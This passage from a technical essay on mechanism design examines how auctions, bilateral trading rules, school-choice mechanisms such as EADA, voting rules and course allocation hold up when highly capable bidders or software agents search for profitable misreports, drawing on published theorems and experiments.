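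The benchmark is demanding because it equals the revenue of a seller who already knew every value. Strategy-proof auctions can't come close to it in general. When a seller can copy a digital good freely, no strategy-proof auction guarantees even a constant fraction of the revenue from the best single price, a result the paper credits to Goldberg and co-authors. For a single item, the NOM guarantee is also zero, because for some bids the auction must give the item away. But that is a worst-case figure, and the two-bidder rule above collects the winner's full bid almost every time.

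Suppose a hotel sells two identical rooms to three bidders who value a room at 10, 8 and 3 dollars. If all bid their true values, the highest bidder pays 10, the second-highest pays nothing and the hotel earns 10. A uniform-price auction would charge both winners 3 and earn 6. But the bidder with a value of 10 would do better to bid 7, because she would then be the lowest winner and get a room for nothing.

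She usually can't know that 7 is the right number, but a superhuman bidder doesn't need to know it to gain from a dishonest bid. Suppose such a bidder has a value of 8 dollars and faces two honest rivals with values uniform from 0 to 10. If it bids honestly, it gains only when exactly one rival outbids it. This happens 32 percent of the time, so its expected gain is 2.56 dollars. A bid of about 5.10 raises the expected gain to about 4.75 dollars. The hotel's guarantee still holds for the bids it receives, but those bids no longer reflect what the rooms are worth to the bidders.

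The method also works in reverse, for a buyer who hires suppliers. For each supplier, there must be some combination of rivals' bids at which it receives the highest payment the rules allow, and another at which it loses. Winners otherwise receive what they bid. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* proves that in one such auction the buyer never pays more than twice the cost of the second-cheapest solution, measured by reported costs. A superhuman supplier would inflate its reported cost. If its true cost is 20 dollars and its only rival honestly reports a cost drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 dollars, bidding 20 earns it no profit, while bidding 60 earns it 16 dollars on average. If both suppliers inflate their bids this way in equilibrium, the buyer's average payment rises from 33 to 67 dollars.

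### Trade between one buyer and one seller

The results on bilateral trade are more mixed, because some goals are impossible even for mechanisms that only have to be NOM. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism that makes every worthwhile trade and keeps both sides willing to take part needs an outside subsidy. One such mechanism charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side can affect its own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But each side gains the whole difference between value and cost, so together they gain twice what the trade creates, and an outsider has to supply the other half. Myerson and Satterthwaite's reasoning implies that when value and cost both range from 0 to 100 dollars, any such mechanism must give the traders at least twice what trade creates on average, so the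 average subsidy must be at least as large as the average gain from trade. If value and cost are both uniformly distributed, that gain is 16.67 dollars, counting the pairs who shouldn't trade as zero.

The theorem also limits what traders can achieve by lying. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium between two expected-payoff maximisers has the same outcomes as some mechanism in which both report honestly, and the theorem covers that mechanism.

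NOM doesn't offer a way around this, even though it doesn't require honesty to maximise expected payoff. Troyan and Morrill proved that a mechanism is obviously manipulable if it makes all worthwhile trades, needs no subsidy and never leaves an honest trader with a loss. Archbold and colleagues then examined the definition's best-case and worst-case conditions separately and found that only one of them rules out such mechanisms.

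If traders compare only best cases, no finite subsidy is enough, even one that lets the seller receive a million times what the buyer pays. Suppose both reports range from 0 to 100. A buyer who reports a value close to zero can still trade with a seller who reports zero, and then pays almost nothing. Honesty must have an equally good best case, so there must be some seller's report at which an honest buyer trades and pays nothing. That report must be zero, because a seller who reports a positive cost has to receive something, and any multiple of a zero payment is zero. The seller therefore gets nothing in that trade. This applies to every buyer, so a seller who reports zero never earns anything. But a seller whose cost is zero could claim a cost of 90 and receive at least 90 when the buyer reports 100, so her best case is better if she lies.

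If traders compare only worst cases, no subsidy is necessary. The buyer and seller trade whenever the bid is at least the asking price. The buyer pays its bid, the seller receives its asking price, and the operator keeps the difference. An honest trader always earns exactly zero, and any lie can earn zero or less, so no lie has a better worst case. Archbold and colleagues mistakenly describe the seller's half of this rule as strategy-proof. A seller with a cost of 20 who meets a bid of 80 earns more by asking 70 than by asking 20. The theorem still holds because it requires only the worst-case comparison.

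An honest trader never gains anything under this rule, so a trader that maximises expected payoff has an incentive to lie. A buyer that expects an honest seller with a uniform cost bids half its value, which is at most 50. A seller that expects an honest buyer asks for the midpoint between its cost and 100, which is at least 50. Two superhuman traders who each expected the other to be honest would therefore almost never trade.

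The buyer and seller do better if each anticipates the other's shading. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v who has any chance of trading bids 16.67 + v/2, and a seller with cost c asks 33.33 + c/2. They trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 33.33 dollars. The table compares this rule with two others. For each bargaining rule, it uses the equilibrium in which bids rise linearly with values and costs.

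| Rule | Average gains, honest traders | Average gains, superhuman traders | Part that superhuman traders keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays or receives its own bid | 16.67 | 12.35 | 9.88 |
| Both trade at the midpoint of their bids | 16.67 | 14.06 | 14.06 |
| Both accept or refuse a fixed price of 50 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 |

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that 14.06 is the most any unsubsidised rule can achieve in this uniform case. The worst-case rule does slightly worse than a fixed price, which is strategy-proof and leaves all the gains with the traders. At least in this case, the worst-case rule loses its whole advantage once the traders maximise expected payoff.

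Archbold and colleagues suggest a version for markets in which one side reasons better than the other. The buyer would pay the seller's asking price, which makes honesty a dominant strategy for the buyer. The seller would receive that price, so only the worst-case comparison gives it a reason to be honest. If the buyer is superhuman and the seller is honest, every worthwhile trade happens and the buyer keeps the entire average gain of 16.67. If the seller is superhuman, it asks for the midpoint between its cost and 100, and the average gain falls to 12.50, of which the seller keeps two thirds.

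They also describe every unsubsidised NOM rule for this setting that leaves no honest trader with a loss, if the designer accepts that some worthwhile trades won't happen. A buyer who reports less than a lower threshold never trades, and one who reports more than an upper threshold always trades. Between the thresholds, whether the buyer trades depends on the seller. All buyers who can trade have the same lowest possible price. A fixed price is the simplest example. But NOM doesn't restrict most prices between the lowest and highest, so a designer can tie them to the buyer's own bid, and a superhuman buyer would then bid below its true value.

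### How efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance works

Kesten proposed efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) in 2010, before the concept of NOM existed, but its classification as NOM has become an argument for using it. The potential gains are substantial. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites an estimate that about 4,300 students in New York's 2006–07 high school match could have had a school they preferred without making any other student worse off. In 2019, the Flemish Ministry of Education took the first steps towards adopting EADA.

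An example adapted from *What You Don't Know Can Help You in School Assignment* (Dur and Morrill, 2018) shows where the waste comes from. Three schools have one seat each.

| Student | List | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X, Z, Y | X | Cleo, Ada, Ben |
| Ben | X, Y, Z | Y | Ben, Cleo, Ada |
| Cleo | Y, X, Z | Z | Ada, Cleo, Ben |

Under deferred acceptance (DA), the assignment takes four rounds.

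1. Ada and Ben apply to X, and Cleo applies to Y. X holds Ada and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Y, which takes him and rejects Cleo.
3. Cleo applies to X, which takes her and rejects Ada.
4. Ada applies to Z and stays there.

Ben ends up at Y and Cleo at X, though each would prefer the other's seat. They can't swap under DA, because Ada also prefers X to her own school and has priority over Ben there. Ada can't get X herself, and her application there only set off the chain of rejections that led to Ben's and Cleo's placements. Kesten calls a student in this position an *interrupter*.

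Under EADA, the clearinghouse asks Ada to waive her priority at X. If she agrees, it deletes X from her list and runs DA again. This time Ada applies to Z, Ben to X and Cleo to Y, and nobody is rejected. Ben and Cleo both get their first choice, and Ada is no worse off. When there are several interrupters, the clearinghouse starts with the one whose rejection came last and repeats the procedure until no consenting interrupter remains. If everyone's lists stay fixed, consenting never harms the student who consents.

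### A lie that remains profitable

Suppose instead that Cleo's true order is Y, Z, X. If everyone is honest, DA gives X to Ada, Y to Ben and Z to Cleo. This assignment has no waste to remove, so EADA doesn't change it, and Cleo gets her second choice.

If Cleo reports Y, X, Z instead, she recreates the earlier example exactly. Her false interest in X makes Ada an interrupter, and EADA removes Ada's claim. Cleo thus uses her high priority at X, a school she doesn't want, to get a seat at Y. Ben moves up from Y to X, and Ada drops from her first choice to her second.

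The lie is risky because if Ben's favourite is Y rather than X, he has no reason to give it up, and Cleo ends up at X. Suppose Y is worth 10 to her, Z 5 and X nothing, and that she knows Ada's list.

| Ben's list | Cleo honest (Y, Z, X) | Cleo lies (Y, X, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 5 | 10 |
| Y, X, Z | 5 | 0 |

A superhuman Cleo would lie whenever she thought it more likely than not that Ben preferred X. If she put the chance at 80 percent, the lie would be worth 8 on average and honesty would be worth 5. The lie is not obvious, because honesty and the lie have the same best case, Y, and the same worst case, X, over all the lists that Ada and Ben might submit.

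EADA meets another loose standard. *Mechanisms for a dynamic many-to-many school choice problem* (2024) cites a proof by Chen and Möller that EADA is *regret-free*. Roughly, this means that an honest student who sees the result can't identify another list that would certainly have done as well and might have done better. If Cleo is honest and sees Ben at Y, she can't tell whether he wanted to be there, so she doesn't know whether the lie would have gotten her Y or X. This might reassure a family looking back at the result, but it doesn't stop a bidder from lying if it weighs probabilities before submitting its list.

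### When every student plays a best reply

Cleo's lie is also central to Dur and Morrill's theorem. They study rules that start from the DA assignment and remove all its waste, as judged by the submitted lists. Such a rule would improve on DA in equilibrium if, for every possible set of true preferences, it had at least one equilibrium that left no student worse off than honest DA, and for some preferences that equilibrium left somebody better off. They prove that none of these rules, including EADA with universal consent, improves on DA in this sense.

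In the example where X is Cleo's last choice, Ben has top priority at Y, so he can safely rank X first and Y second, and no other ordering of those two is ever better for him. If he does this, Cleo can guarantee herself Y by listing Y, X, Z, whatever Ada reports, and she won't accept anything worse. So in every equilibrium Ben gets X, Cleo gets Y and Ada gets Z. Under DA, Ada would have gotten X, her first choice.

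Ada's consent now hurts her. If Cleo knew that Ada would refuse to waive her priority, Cleo would expect the lie to leave her at X and would report honestly. Consenting is guaranteed to be harmless only if the other students' lists stay the same. A superhuman adviser acting for Ada would advise her to refuse in advance and would make sure that Cleo's adviser knew.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that every student knows everyone's preferences and priorities, that nobody randomises, and that nobody submits a list when another list would always do at least as well and sometimes better. A superhuman bidder as defined here doesn't know the others' preferences. Dur and Morrill reply that students need only predict their own DA assignment, which families in a large district can often do from past admission thresholds. That seems enough for some of their results, but Cleo also needs a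 good idea of what Ben wants. The failure also occurs in a particular example, in which two students gain and one loses, so the theorem doesn't show that EADA does worse than DA on average, or even often.

Dur and Morrill also found a manipulable rule that does better in equilibrium. It runs DA but lets each student list only two schools. When each school has one seat, this rule always has an equilibrium in which nobody does worse than under honest DA, and sometimes everyone affected does better. A student who expects to end up at her third choice has to list it, which leaves room for only one of the two schools she prefers, so she causes fewer pointless rejections.

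Under this rule, students must be able to predict where they will be assigned. A student who lists her two favourites may get no school, and some of the rule's equilibria are worse than DA. In an experiment by Calsamiglia and co-authors that limited participants' lists to three schools, poor coordination made the assignments less efficient. Superhuman students would predict better, but they would still have to coordinate on the same equilibrium.

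### NOM as a prediction about people

These calculations don't refute NOM as a theory of human behaviour. Troyan and Morrill offered the definition as a prediction about people with limited reasoning, not as a guarantee against every kind of participant. If people don't find the profitable lies in EADA, a city whose families fill in their own lists can still benefit from it, even if a computer could find those lies easily.

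The experiment by Cerrone and colleagues gives this defence its best support. Its 500 student participants played under either DA or one of three versions of EADA, in which they could opt in to the waiver, could opt out or had no choice. Each group played twenty rounds, with fixed preferences and full information about the market. According to a later summary in *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 67 percent of reports were truthful under EADA and 44 percent under DA. EADA produced an assignment without waste in 44 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the version, and DA in 6 percent.

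Cerrone and colleagues found more truth-telling under EADA than under DA, even in the two of their three markets where some participants could gain by lying under EADA. They suggest that EADA is so complicated that people give up looking for a successful lie and tell the truth instead. Forcing everyone to waive their priorities made the assignments more efficient but lowered truth-telling, so honesty did not depend only on how hard the mechanism was to manipulate.

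Freer and colleagues found no statistically significant gap. In their experiment, only 26 percent of parents reported truthfully under DA and 29 percent under EADA. The 324 parents competed in groups of 18 for seats at seven schools, and each earned 55 pounds for a place at their top choice. Each parent submitted one list that counted, and knew their own priorities and how many competitors ranked each school first. The two experiments differed in the number of rounds, the information participants had and the kind of people who took part, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results.

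The parents' behaviour doesn't fit the assumption that people lie only when the benefit is obvious. About seven in ten lied under EADA, and slightly more lied under DA, where lying can never help. The results better support the weaker claim that people rarely find the lies that would help them. None of the lies under EADA helped the parent who told it, and only 6 percent did under the rank-minimising mechanism, which is also NOM. However, the lying removed most of EADA's advantage over DA. Parents' average placement improved only from 2.84 under DA to 2.74 under EADA, where 1 is a first choice.

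The defence is weaker for the Willy Wonka auctions. People bid below their values in first-price auctions, and the two-bidder rule differs from a first-price auction only when somebody bids exactly zero. That exception seems unlikely to make people bid their true values, so the seller's guarantee may fail with ordinary bidders as well as superhuman ones.

For school choice, the prediction would need retesting if families let software write their lists. Today's language models may not be the immediate threat, since Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found them more truthful than people under both DA and EADA. In the parents' experiment, participants with higher scores on a reasoning test lied more under every mechanism. Under EADA they seem to have got worse schools as a result, though the strength of that evidence varied with the measure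 of ability. A superhuman student would avoid this mistake, because it would lie only when, given its beliefs, it expected to do better by lying.

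## Computation, information and market size as barriers to manipulation

Rules that are only non-obviously manipulable (NOM) work as intended if participants miss the lies that would benefit them. The argument that superhuman bidders would defeat such rules has five steps:

1. The rule has profitable manipulations.
2. People don't use them because they can't find them.
3. A superhuman bidder can find them.
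4. It will use them.
5. So the rule's protection fails when superhuman bidders take part.

By definition, any rule that is not strategy-proof has profitable manipulations. A bidder that maximises its owner's expected payoff will use the ones it expects to profit from, though only experiments can show whether today's language models behave that way. The claims about who can find manipulations are less certain, partly because people who can't find a profitable lie may still lie. Many parents did so in Freer, Klein and Ortega's school-choice experiment.

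A participant may fail to find a worthwhile manipulation because it cannot do the calculation, lacks facts about the other participants, or is in a market so large that no lie would gain it much. Greater reasoning power removes only the first obstacle.

### Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

Voting researchers have tried to use computational difficulty as a defence against manipulation. They had few alternatives, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that dictatorships are the only strategy-proof voting rules when at least three candidates can win. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, credits Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with proposing that voters may have little choice but to be honest if working out a successful lie takes too much computation.

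In their version of the problem, the manipulator knows every other vote and must determine whether any ranking she could submit would make a chosen candidate win. They proved that this is *NP-hard* for second-order Copeland, a rule that scores candidates by their head-to-head contests. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems efficiently, including general timetabling. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Bartholdi and Orlin soon proved the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the voters' next choices.

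Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, shows how a small change can make a simple voting rule hard to manipulate. Before an ordinary election, officials announce a pairing of the candidates, and only the winner of each head-to-head contest goes through. Suppose the other votes leave 30 of these contests exactly tied. The manipulator's ranking decides each of the 30 separately, so she can choose among about a billion sets of survivors. Conitzer arranges the other votes so that the manipulator's favourite wins only if the survivors meet a long list of conditions, such as "at least one of candidates 3, 8 and 21 must survive". Finding a set of survivors that meets every condition is a standard NP-hard problem.

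But NP-hardness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, it implies that no efficient method works on every election. It doesn't show how often hard elections occur. One that depends on thirty exact ties, for example, would be very unlikely in a real vote.

Elections with few candidates are also easy to search. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, so a computer that knows the other votes can try them all. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Proofs that manipulation is computationally hard for a single voter rely on the number of candidates growing without limit. When a group of voters manipulates together and votes carry different weights, as they do at shareholder meetings, hardness proofs can apply to as few as three candidates.

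Manipulations are usually easy to compute, even in large elections. Under the Borda rule, which awards points for each position on a ballot, it is NP-hard for two voters to compute a joint manipulation. Yet Walsh reports that simple step-by-step methods found the best manipulation in the vast majority of randomly generated elections. He and his co-authors also computed manipulations of the single transferable vote in a reasonable time with hundreds of candidates. They found hard cases under the veto rule when the votes were highly correlated and the election was finely balanced, but adding a single voter with an unrelated opinion made them easy again.

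Walsh also describes a theorem by Procaccia and Rosenschein that helps explain why hard cases are rare. For many scoring rules and distributions of votes, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the result, while a much larger one almost always can. With 10,000 voters, the hard cases would involve coalitions of roughly 100. An impossibility result by Conitzer suggests that nobody is likely to find a reasonable voting rule that is usually hard to manipulate.

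A superhuman bidder can by definition compute the outcome of every report, so computational hardness gives no protection against it. Real software will always have limits, but only rare cases exceed them, and a designer can't count on an ordinary election being one of those cases.

### A rule that benefits when manipulation fails

Theorists often cite the revelation principle to justify considering only truthful rules. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain the principle by imagining an interface between the participants and a manipulable rule. Participants tell the interface their true preferences, and it submits whatever false reports they would have chosen themselves. Nobody has a reason to lie to the interface, and the outcomes are the same as without it.

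The interface is based on the assumption that participants would have found the best lies without it. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) showed that a designer can sometimes do better when this assumption is false. The proof is in Conitzer's thesis and can be restated as a problem of choosing a team.

Suppose an organiser must choose a team of fixed size from a large group in which some pairs quarrel. A team is harmonious if it contains no quarrelling pair, and finding a harmonious team of a given size is NP-hard. Ann may have one favourite team or none. Bo reports nothing and likes teams that contain a quarrelling pair.

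| Ann's true preference | Team chosen | Ann's payoff | Bo's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a favourite | Her favourite, harmonious | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Has a favourite | Her favourite, quarrelling | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Has a favourite | Another team, harmonious | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a favourite | Another team, quarrelling | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No favourite | Any harmonious team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No favourite | Any quarrelling team | 0 | 2 | 2 |

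If Ann names a favourite, the organiser should choose it. If she says she has none, a quarrelling team gives the higher total. But Ann could then do better by finding a harmonious team and claiming it as her favourite. The best truthful rule therefore has to give her a harmonious team whenever one exists, which reduces the total to 1 and requires the organiser to solve the hard problem.

Now suppose the organiser picks a quarrelling team when Ann reports no favourite. If Ann can find a harmonious team, she lies and gets it, and the total is 1, the same as under the best truthful rule. If she can't find one, the total is 2. This rule is never worse than the best truthful rule, and it is better whenever a harmonious team exists but Ann fails to find one. A superhuman Ann would never fail, so the organiser would lose the extra unit but would still avoid the computation.

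The example has limited practical importance. It allows neither payments nor random choices, and Conitzer leaves open whether the result extends to settings that allow them. The proof also assumes that Ann is as likely to have no favourite as to have any particular one. With 100 people and a team of 20, she would have no favourite about once in 5 × 10²⁰ cases, so the average gain is negligible.

Other manipulable rules have no such floor. In the earlier trading example, superhuman traders gained slightly less in total when each side paid or received its own bid than they would have at a fixed price, which is strategy-proof. A designer who relies on manipulation being hard to compute therefore needs to compare the outcome after successful manipulation with the best strategy-proof alternative.

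Some incentive guarantees are defined in terms of what bidders can compute. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) calls an action *feasibly dominant* if, roughly, the bidder's limited method for revising its action would not find a better one, whatever the others did. If the bidder gets better software, truth-telling may stop being feasibly dominant, even under the same auction rules. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a different failure of the revelation principle, which occurs when sending a complete description of one's preferences is too burdensome. Faster computation might make honesty more attractive in that case.

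### What a manipulator needs to know

A voter who can calculate perfectly may still not know how to vote. Suppose 15 people vote by *instant runoff*, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. One of them, Dana, prefers A to C and C to B. Of the other 14 voters, six rank A first, four rank B first and four rank C first. All of B's supporters rank C second. If two candidates tie for last place, a coin toss decides which one to eliminate.

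If Dana votes honestly, B and C tie for last with four votes each. If she ranks B first, C is eliminated at once. Whether that helps her depends on where C's votes go.

| Second choice of C's supporters | Dana votes honestly | Dana ranks B first |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or C wins, with equal chance | A wins |
| B | B or C wins, with equal chance | B wins |

Dana's lie elects her favourite in one case and her least favourite in the other. The first-place totals are the same in both, so she cannot work out from them which case she is in, however much she calculates. She could work it out from a poll showing whether A would beat B head to head.

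In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured how much such information helps a manipulator. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's valuation of every candidate and a summary of the electorate's opinions, then chose a ranking to submit, which could be the honest one. During training, the researchers rewarded each network for choosing rankings that would have been best given everyone's votes.

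Of the six kinds of summary, one gave the candidates' first-place totals and another gave only the order of those totals. Three described the head-to-head contests, giving the winners, the exact margins or the order of the margins. The last gave only the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly. A network's score was its average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. The comparison was the gain of an ideal manipulator that knew every vote and always chose the best ranking.

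The eight voting rules were plurality, Borda, instant runoff and five *Condorcet* rules, which elect the candidate who beats every other head to head whenever there is one. The researchers generated some elections in which voters' opinions were independent, some in which opinions clustered around a common ranking, and some in which voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates.

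When voters' opinions were independent or clustered, large enough networks that knew only who would win each head-to-head contest learned to manipulate all eight rules. Exact margins added little, except under Borda and Black's rule, which uses Borda when no candidate beats all the others. First-place totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they were enough to manipulate plurality but hardly any other rule.

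Borda was highly manipulable, even by small networks. Instant runoff resisted manipulation by the networks well, although the ideal manipulator gained more from it than from some of the other rules. Two Condorcet rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the least manipulable overall. In the elections generated from a map, even the best networks found no profitable way to manipulate Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

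The results for Nanson's rule also show that worst-case hardness can be a weak barrier to manipulation. Manipulating the rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to manipulate it profitably in the other two kinds of election.

The networks fall short of the ideal manipulator because they lack information and learn imperfectly. A superhuman voter with the same summary would do at least as well as the best network. Some networks did worse on average than if they had voted honestly, but a superhuman voter would not, because it could vote honestly whenever it expected no gain from manipulating. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on what a voter can achieve with partial information. However, it covers only a single manipulator facing honest voters, and its method becomes impractical beyond six candidates.

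### How data replaces missing information

The same distinction between reasoning and information applies to auctions. In the earlier auction, the higher of two reports wins and the winner pays half of that report. Ann's value is 40 dollars, and Bo honestly reports a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 dollars.

| What Ann knows about Bo's report | Her best report | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
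| Only that it is uniform from 0 to 100 | 40 | 8.00 |
| Whether it is above or below 50 | 65 if above, 40 if below | 9.13 |
| The exact amount | Just above Bo's report if that is below 80, otherwise any losing report | 16.00 |

In the top row, Ann can compute the consequence of every possible lie and still has no reason to tell one. In the other rows, she is no better at calculating but has better information, which makes lying profitable and can double her gain.

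Repeated play can provide such information. If Bo bids for the same kind of contract every week and his costs change slowly, his past bids reveal roughly what he will bid next. A superhuman bidder could learn far more from thousands of old auction records than a person could. In matching, past admission thresholds can give families similar information.

Records of past auctions help Ann when bidders' values persist, when they are correlated with something she can observe, or when she didn't already know the distribution. If Bo's value is drawn afresh each week from a distribution she knows, even a century of records leaves her in the top row. A designer can limit what Ann learns by withholding losing bids or publishing only aggregate results, though this also makes it harder for bidders to check that the auctioneer is honest.

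### Gains shrink in large markets

Even a bidder with excellent information may gain little by lying in a large market. Azevedo and Budish formalized this idea in 2019 as *strategy-proofness in the large* (SP-L). Suppose the other participants' reports are drawn independently from the same distribution, in which every possible report has a positive probability. A participant knows the distribution but not the reports. A mechanism is SP-L if, for any such distribution and any ε > 0, there is a market size beyond which no participant can raise her expected payoff by more than ε by lying.

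An auction with half as many identical units as bidders shows why the gains from lying shrink as the number of bidders grows. Each bidder wants one unit, values are uniform from 0 to 100 dollars, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. If the others bid honestly, a winner who knew all the bids would lower hers to just above the highest losing bid. The price would then fall by the original gap between the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid. With n bidders, this gap averages 100/(n + 1) dollars. A bidder wins half the time, so her average gain from lying is 50/(n + 1) dollars.

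| Bidders | Average profit from honesty | Average extra profit from lying with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.09 | $4.55 |
| 100 | $12.13 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 | $12.46 | $0.05 |

With a thousand bidders, even one who has seen every bid gains an average of only five cents from manipulation, and a superhuman bidder without that knowledge gains less. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, explain the intuition in terms of *price-takers*. If a participant can't affect prices and receives the best thing she can afford at them, she has no reason to misreport what she wants.

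Market size doesn't protect every auction rule from manipulation. If the winners in this auction paid their own bids instead, the lowest winning bid in a very large market would be close to 50 dollars. A bidder with a value of 80 could then bid slightly more than 50 and gain almost 30, however many others took part, while an honest bid would earn her nothing.

A person may not bother to lie for a gain of five cents, but a program that has already done the calculation might. Conitzer warns that if designers assume incentives are too small for participants to respond to, a mechanism may lose its desirable properties entirely when participants do respond.

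### A search for manipulations in course allocation

The definition of SP-L doesn't specify how large a market must be, and in some cases the general theorem requires an unrealistically large one. Budish and colleagues studied one such case, a rule for assigning university courses called *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* (A-CEEI). Students receive budgets of artificial money that are equal except for small random differences, which break ties. Software then searches for course prices at which every student can have the best schedule she can afford and no course is overfilled.

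Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), a mechanism for assigning students to courses, is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L). But the theorem's guarantee is meaningful only when students greatly outnumber the possible preference lists, each of which ranks every possible schedule. If a student takes five courses out of 50, there are about 2.1 million schedules, and the number of ways to rank them far exceeds the number of students at any university.

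Budish and colleagues therefore searched for manipulations by computer. This was practical only because they had developed a much faster way to run the rule. In one test, their software found an exact solution in under a minute, while the earlier commercial software had not found one after four hours.

The search began with a student's true report. It raised or lowered the stated value of one course at a time, by factors from 2 to 16,000, kept the change that most improved her average result, and repeated this until no single change helped. Because each estimate used only five simulated runs, the researchers retested every apparent success with up to 200 more and discarded those that were not statistically significant.

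They ran the search on preferences from three business schools, under two assumptions about what a student knows. In the first, she knows everyone else's preferences but not the random budget differences. In the second, she knows only what kinds of students take part, and the simulation draws her competitors at random from the real students.

At two of the schools, with about 150 and 500 students, no more than one student could gain by lying in any test of any version of A-CEEI. The third school had about 500 students and produced the results below. The last row is for a mechanism used at Harvard Business School that researchers already knew to be manipulable.

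| Mechanism | Manipulations found, others' preferences known | Average gain | Manipulations found, competitors drawn at random | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-CEEI without an envy constraint | 21 | 13.5% | 20 | 7.4% |
| A-CEEI with the standard envy constraint | 15 | 8.5% | 11 | 4.7% |
| A-CEEI with the new envy constraint | 1 | 0.02% | 0 | – |
| Harvard Business School mechanism | 107 | 23.5% | 117 | 20.7% |

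The fast version is SP-L because of the standard constraint that no student may prefer the schedule of someone with a worse random rank. But the constraint also made one of the manipulations possible. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course. Alice also wants to do independent research, which she likes even more than the course and which is free and has unlimited places. Bob's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full.

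If Bob misses the computing seat, he will buy a place in the economics course, which is already full. To avoid this, the software adjusts the budgets slightly so that Bob can afford computing and Alice can't. The envy constraint allows this, even if Alice has the better rank, because she wouldn't trade her research place for Bob's computing seat. But if she claims to like research less than computing, she appears to envy Bob, and the software can no longer set her budget below his. This raises her chance of getting the computing seat, and she still gets her research place.

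This lie never hurts Alice, so she needs very little information to use it. It is simple in hindsight, but Budish and colleagues did not predict it in more than a year of work on the project. They then changed the constraint to account for the free courses a student could add to someone else's schedule. Under the new constraint, an honest Alice counts as envying Bob, because she would prefer his computing seat plus research to research alone.

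The search found almost nothing to exploit under the new constraint, but it changed only one course at a time, and a superhuman student could try combinations of changes. However, real students know less than the search assumed. At the third school, the average gain from lying under the first two versions of A-CEEI fell by almost half when the student no longer knew her competitors' preferences. The study also treats the preferences students reported as their true ones. Two of the researchers, Budish and Othman, are founding directors of the company that sells the course-allocation software.

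The search also shows that people can use a manipulation they could never have found themselves. Someone with a computer can find Alice's trick once and explain it to other students in a sentence. Conitzer and Sandholm anticipated this problem with software agents. They noted that once an expert has written a manipulation algorithm, large numbers of agents can copy it, including agents that represent unsophisticated people.

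### One system bidding for many clients

If a thousand bidders use copies of the same program and each copy bids only to increase its own client's profit, each bidder is still small relative to the market. The market-size argument fails when one system coordinates the bids to increase the clients' combined profit.

Take a very large version of the earlier auction, with half as many units as bidders and values uniform from 0 to 100. One system bids for a share s of the bidders, and everyone else is honest. The system can reduce the price by letting only a fraction w of its clients win, choosing those with the highest values. If p is the price divided by 100, supply equals demand when

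(1 − s)(1 − p) + sw = 1/2.

The clients' average profit, also divided by 100, is w(1 − w/2 − p). It is highest when w = 1/(2(1 + s)), where it exceeds the profit from honest bidding by a proportion s²/(1 − s²), regardless of the number of bidders.

| Share of bidders the system represents | Share of its clients who win | Price | Increase in clients' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | $50.00 | 0.01% |
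| 10% | 45.5% | $49.49 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 41.7% | $47.92 | 4.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | $33.33 | 33.3% |

This is demand reduction spread across many clients, and it has little effect until the system represents a substantial share of the market. Some clients get nothing, though they would have bought a unit at a profit if everyone had bid honestly. At a share of 50 percent, these are the clients with values between 50 and 67 dollars. The owner of several television stations can accept a loss on one of them, but separate clients might leave a service that sacrificed them, unless it compensated them or they never found out.

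A single bidder can also pretend to be several. Suppose a seller offers two paintings through the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays for the loss they cause the other bidders. Ann values the pair at 80 dollars and has no use for one painting alone. A dealer bids 100 dollars for the pair, so Ann loses if she bids honestly.

If Ann instead registers under two names, and each name bids 100 for a different painting, VCG gives her both, for a total value of 200. The other bidders, including the second name, get a total value of 100 whether or not the first name takes part, so the first name pays nothing. The same is true of the second name, so Ann gets both paintings for free. She could lose money this way if someone else badly wanted a single painting, because she would then have to pay for displacing that bidder.

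VCG is strategy-proof, which means that a bidder using one name cannot gain from a false report, but Ann bid under two names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara showed in 2002 that no auction for combinations of goods can both choose the best allocation in every case and be safe against bids under false names. A seller who wants to keep VCG has to verify who is behind each bid.

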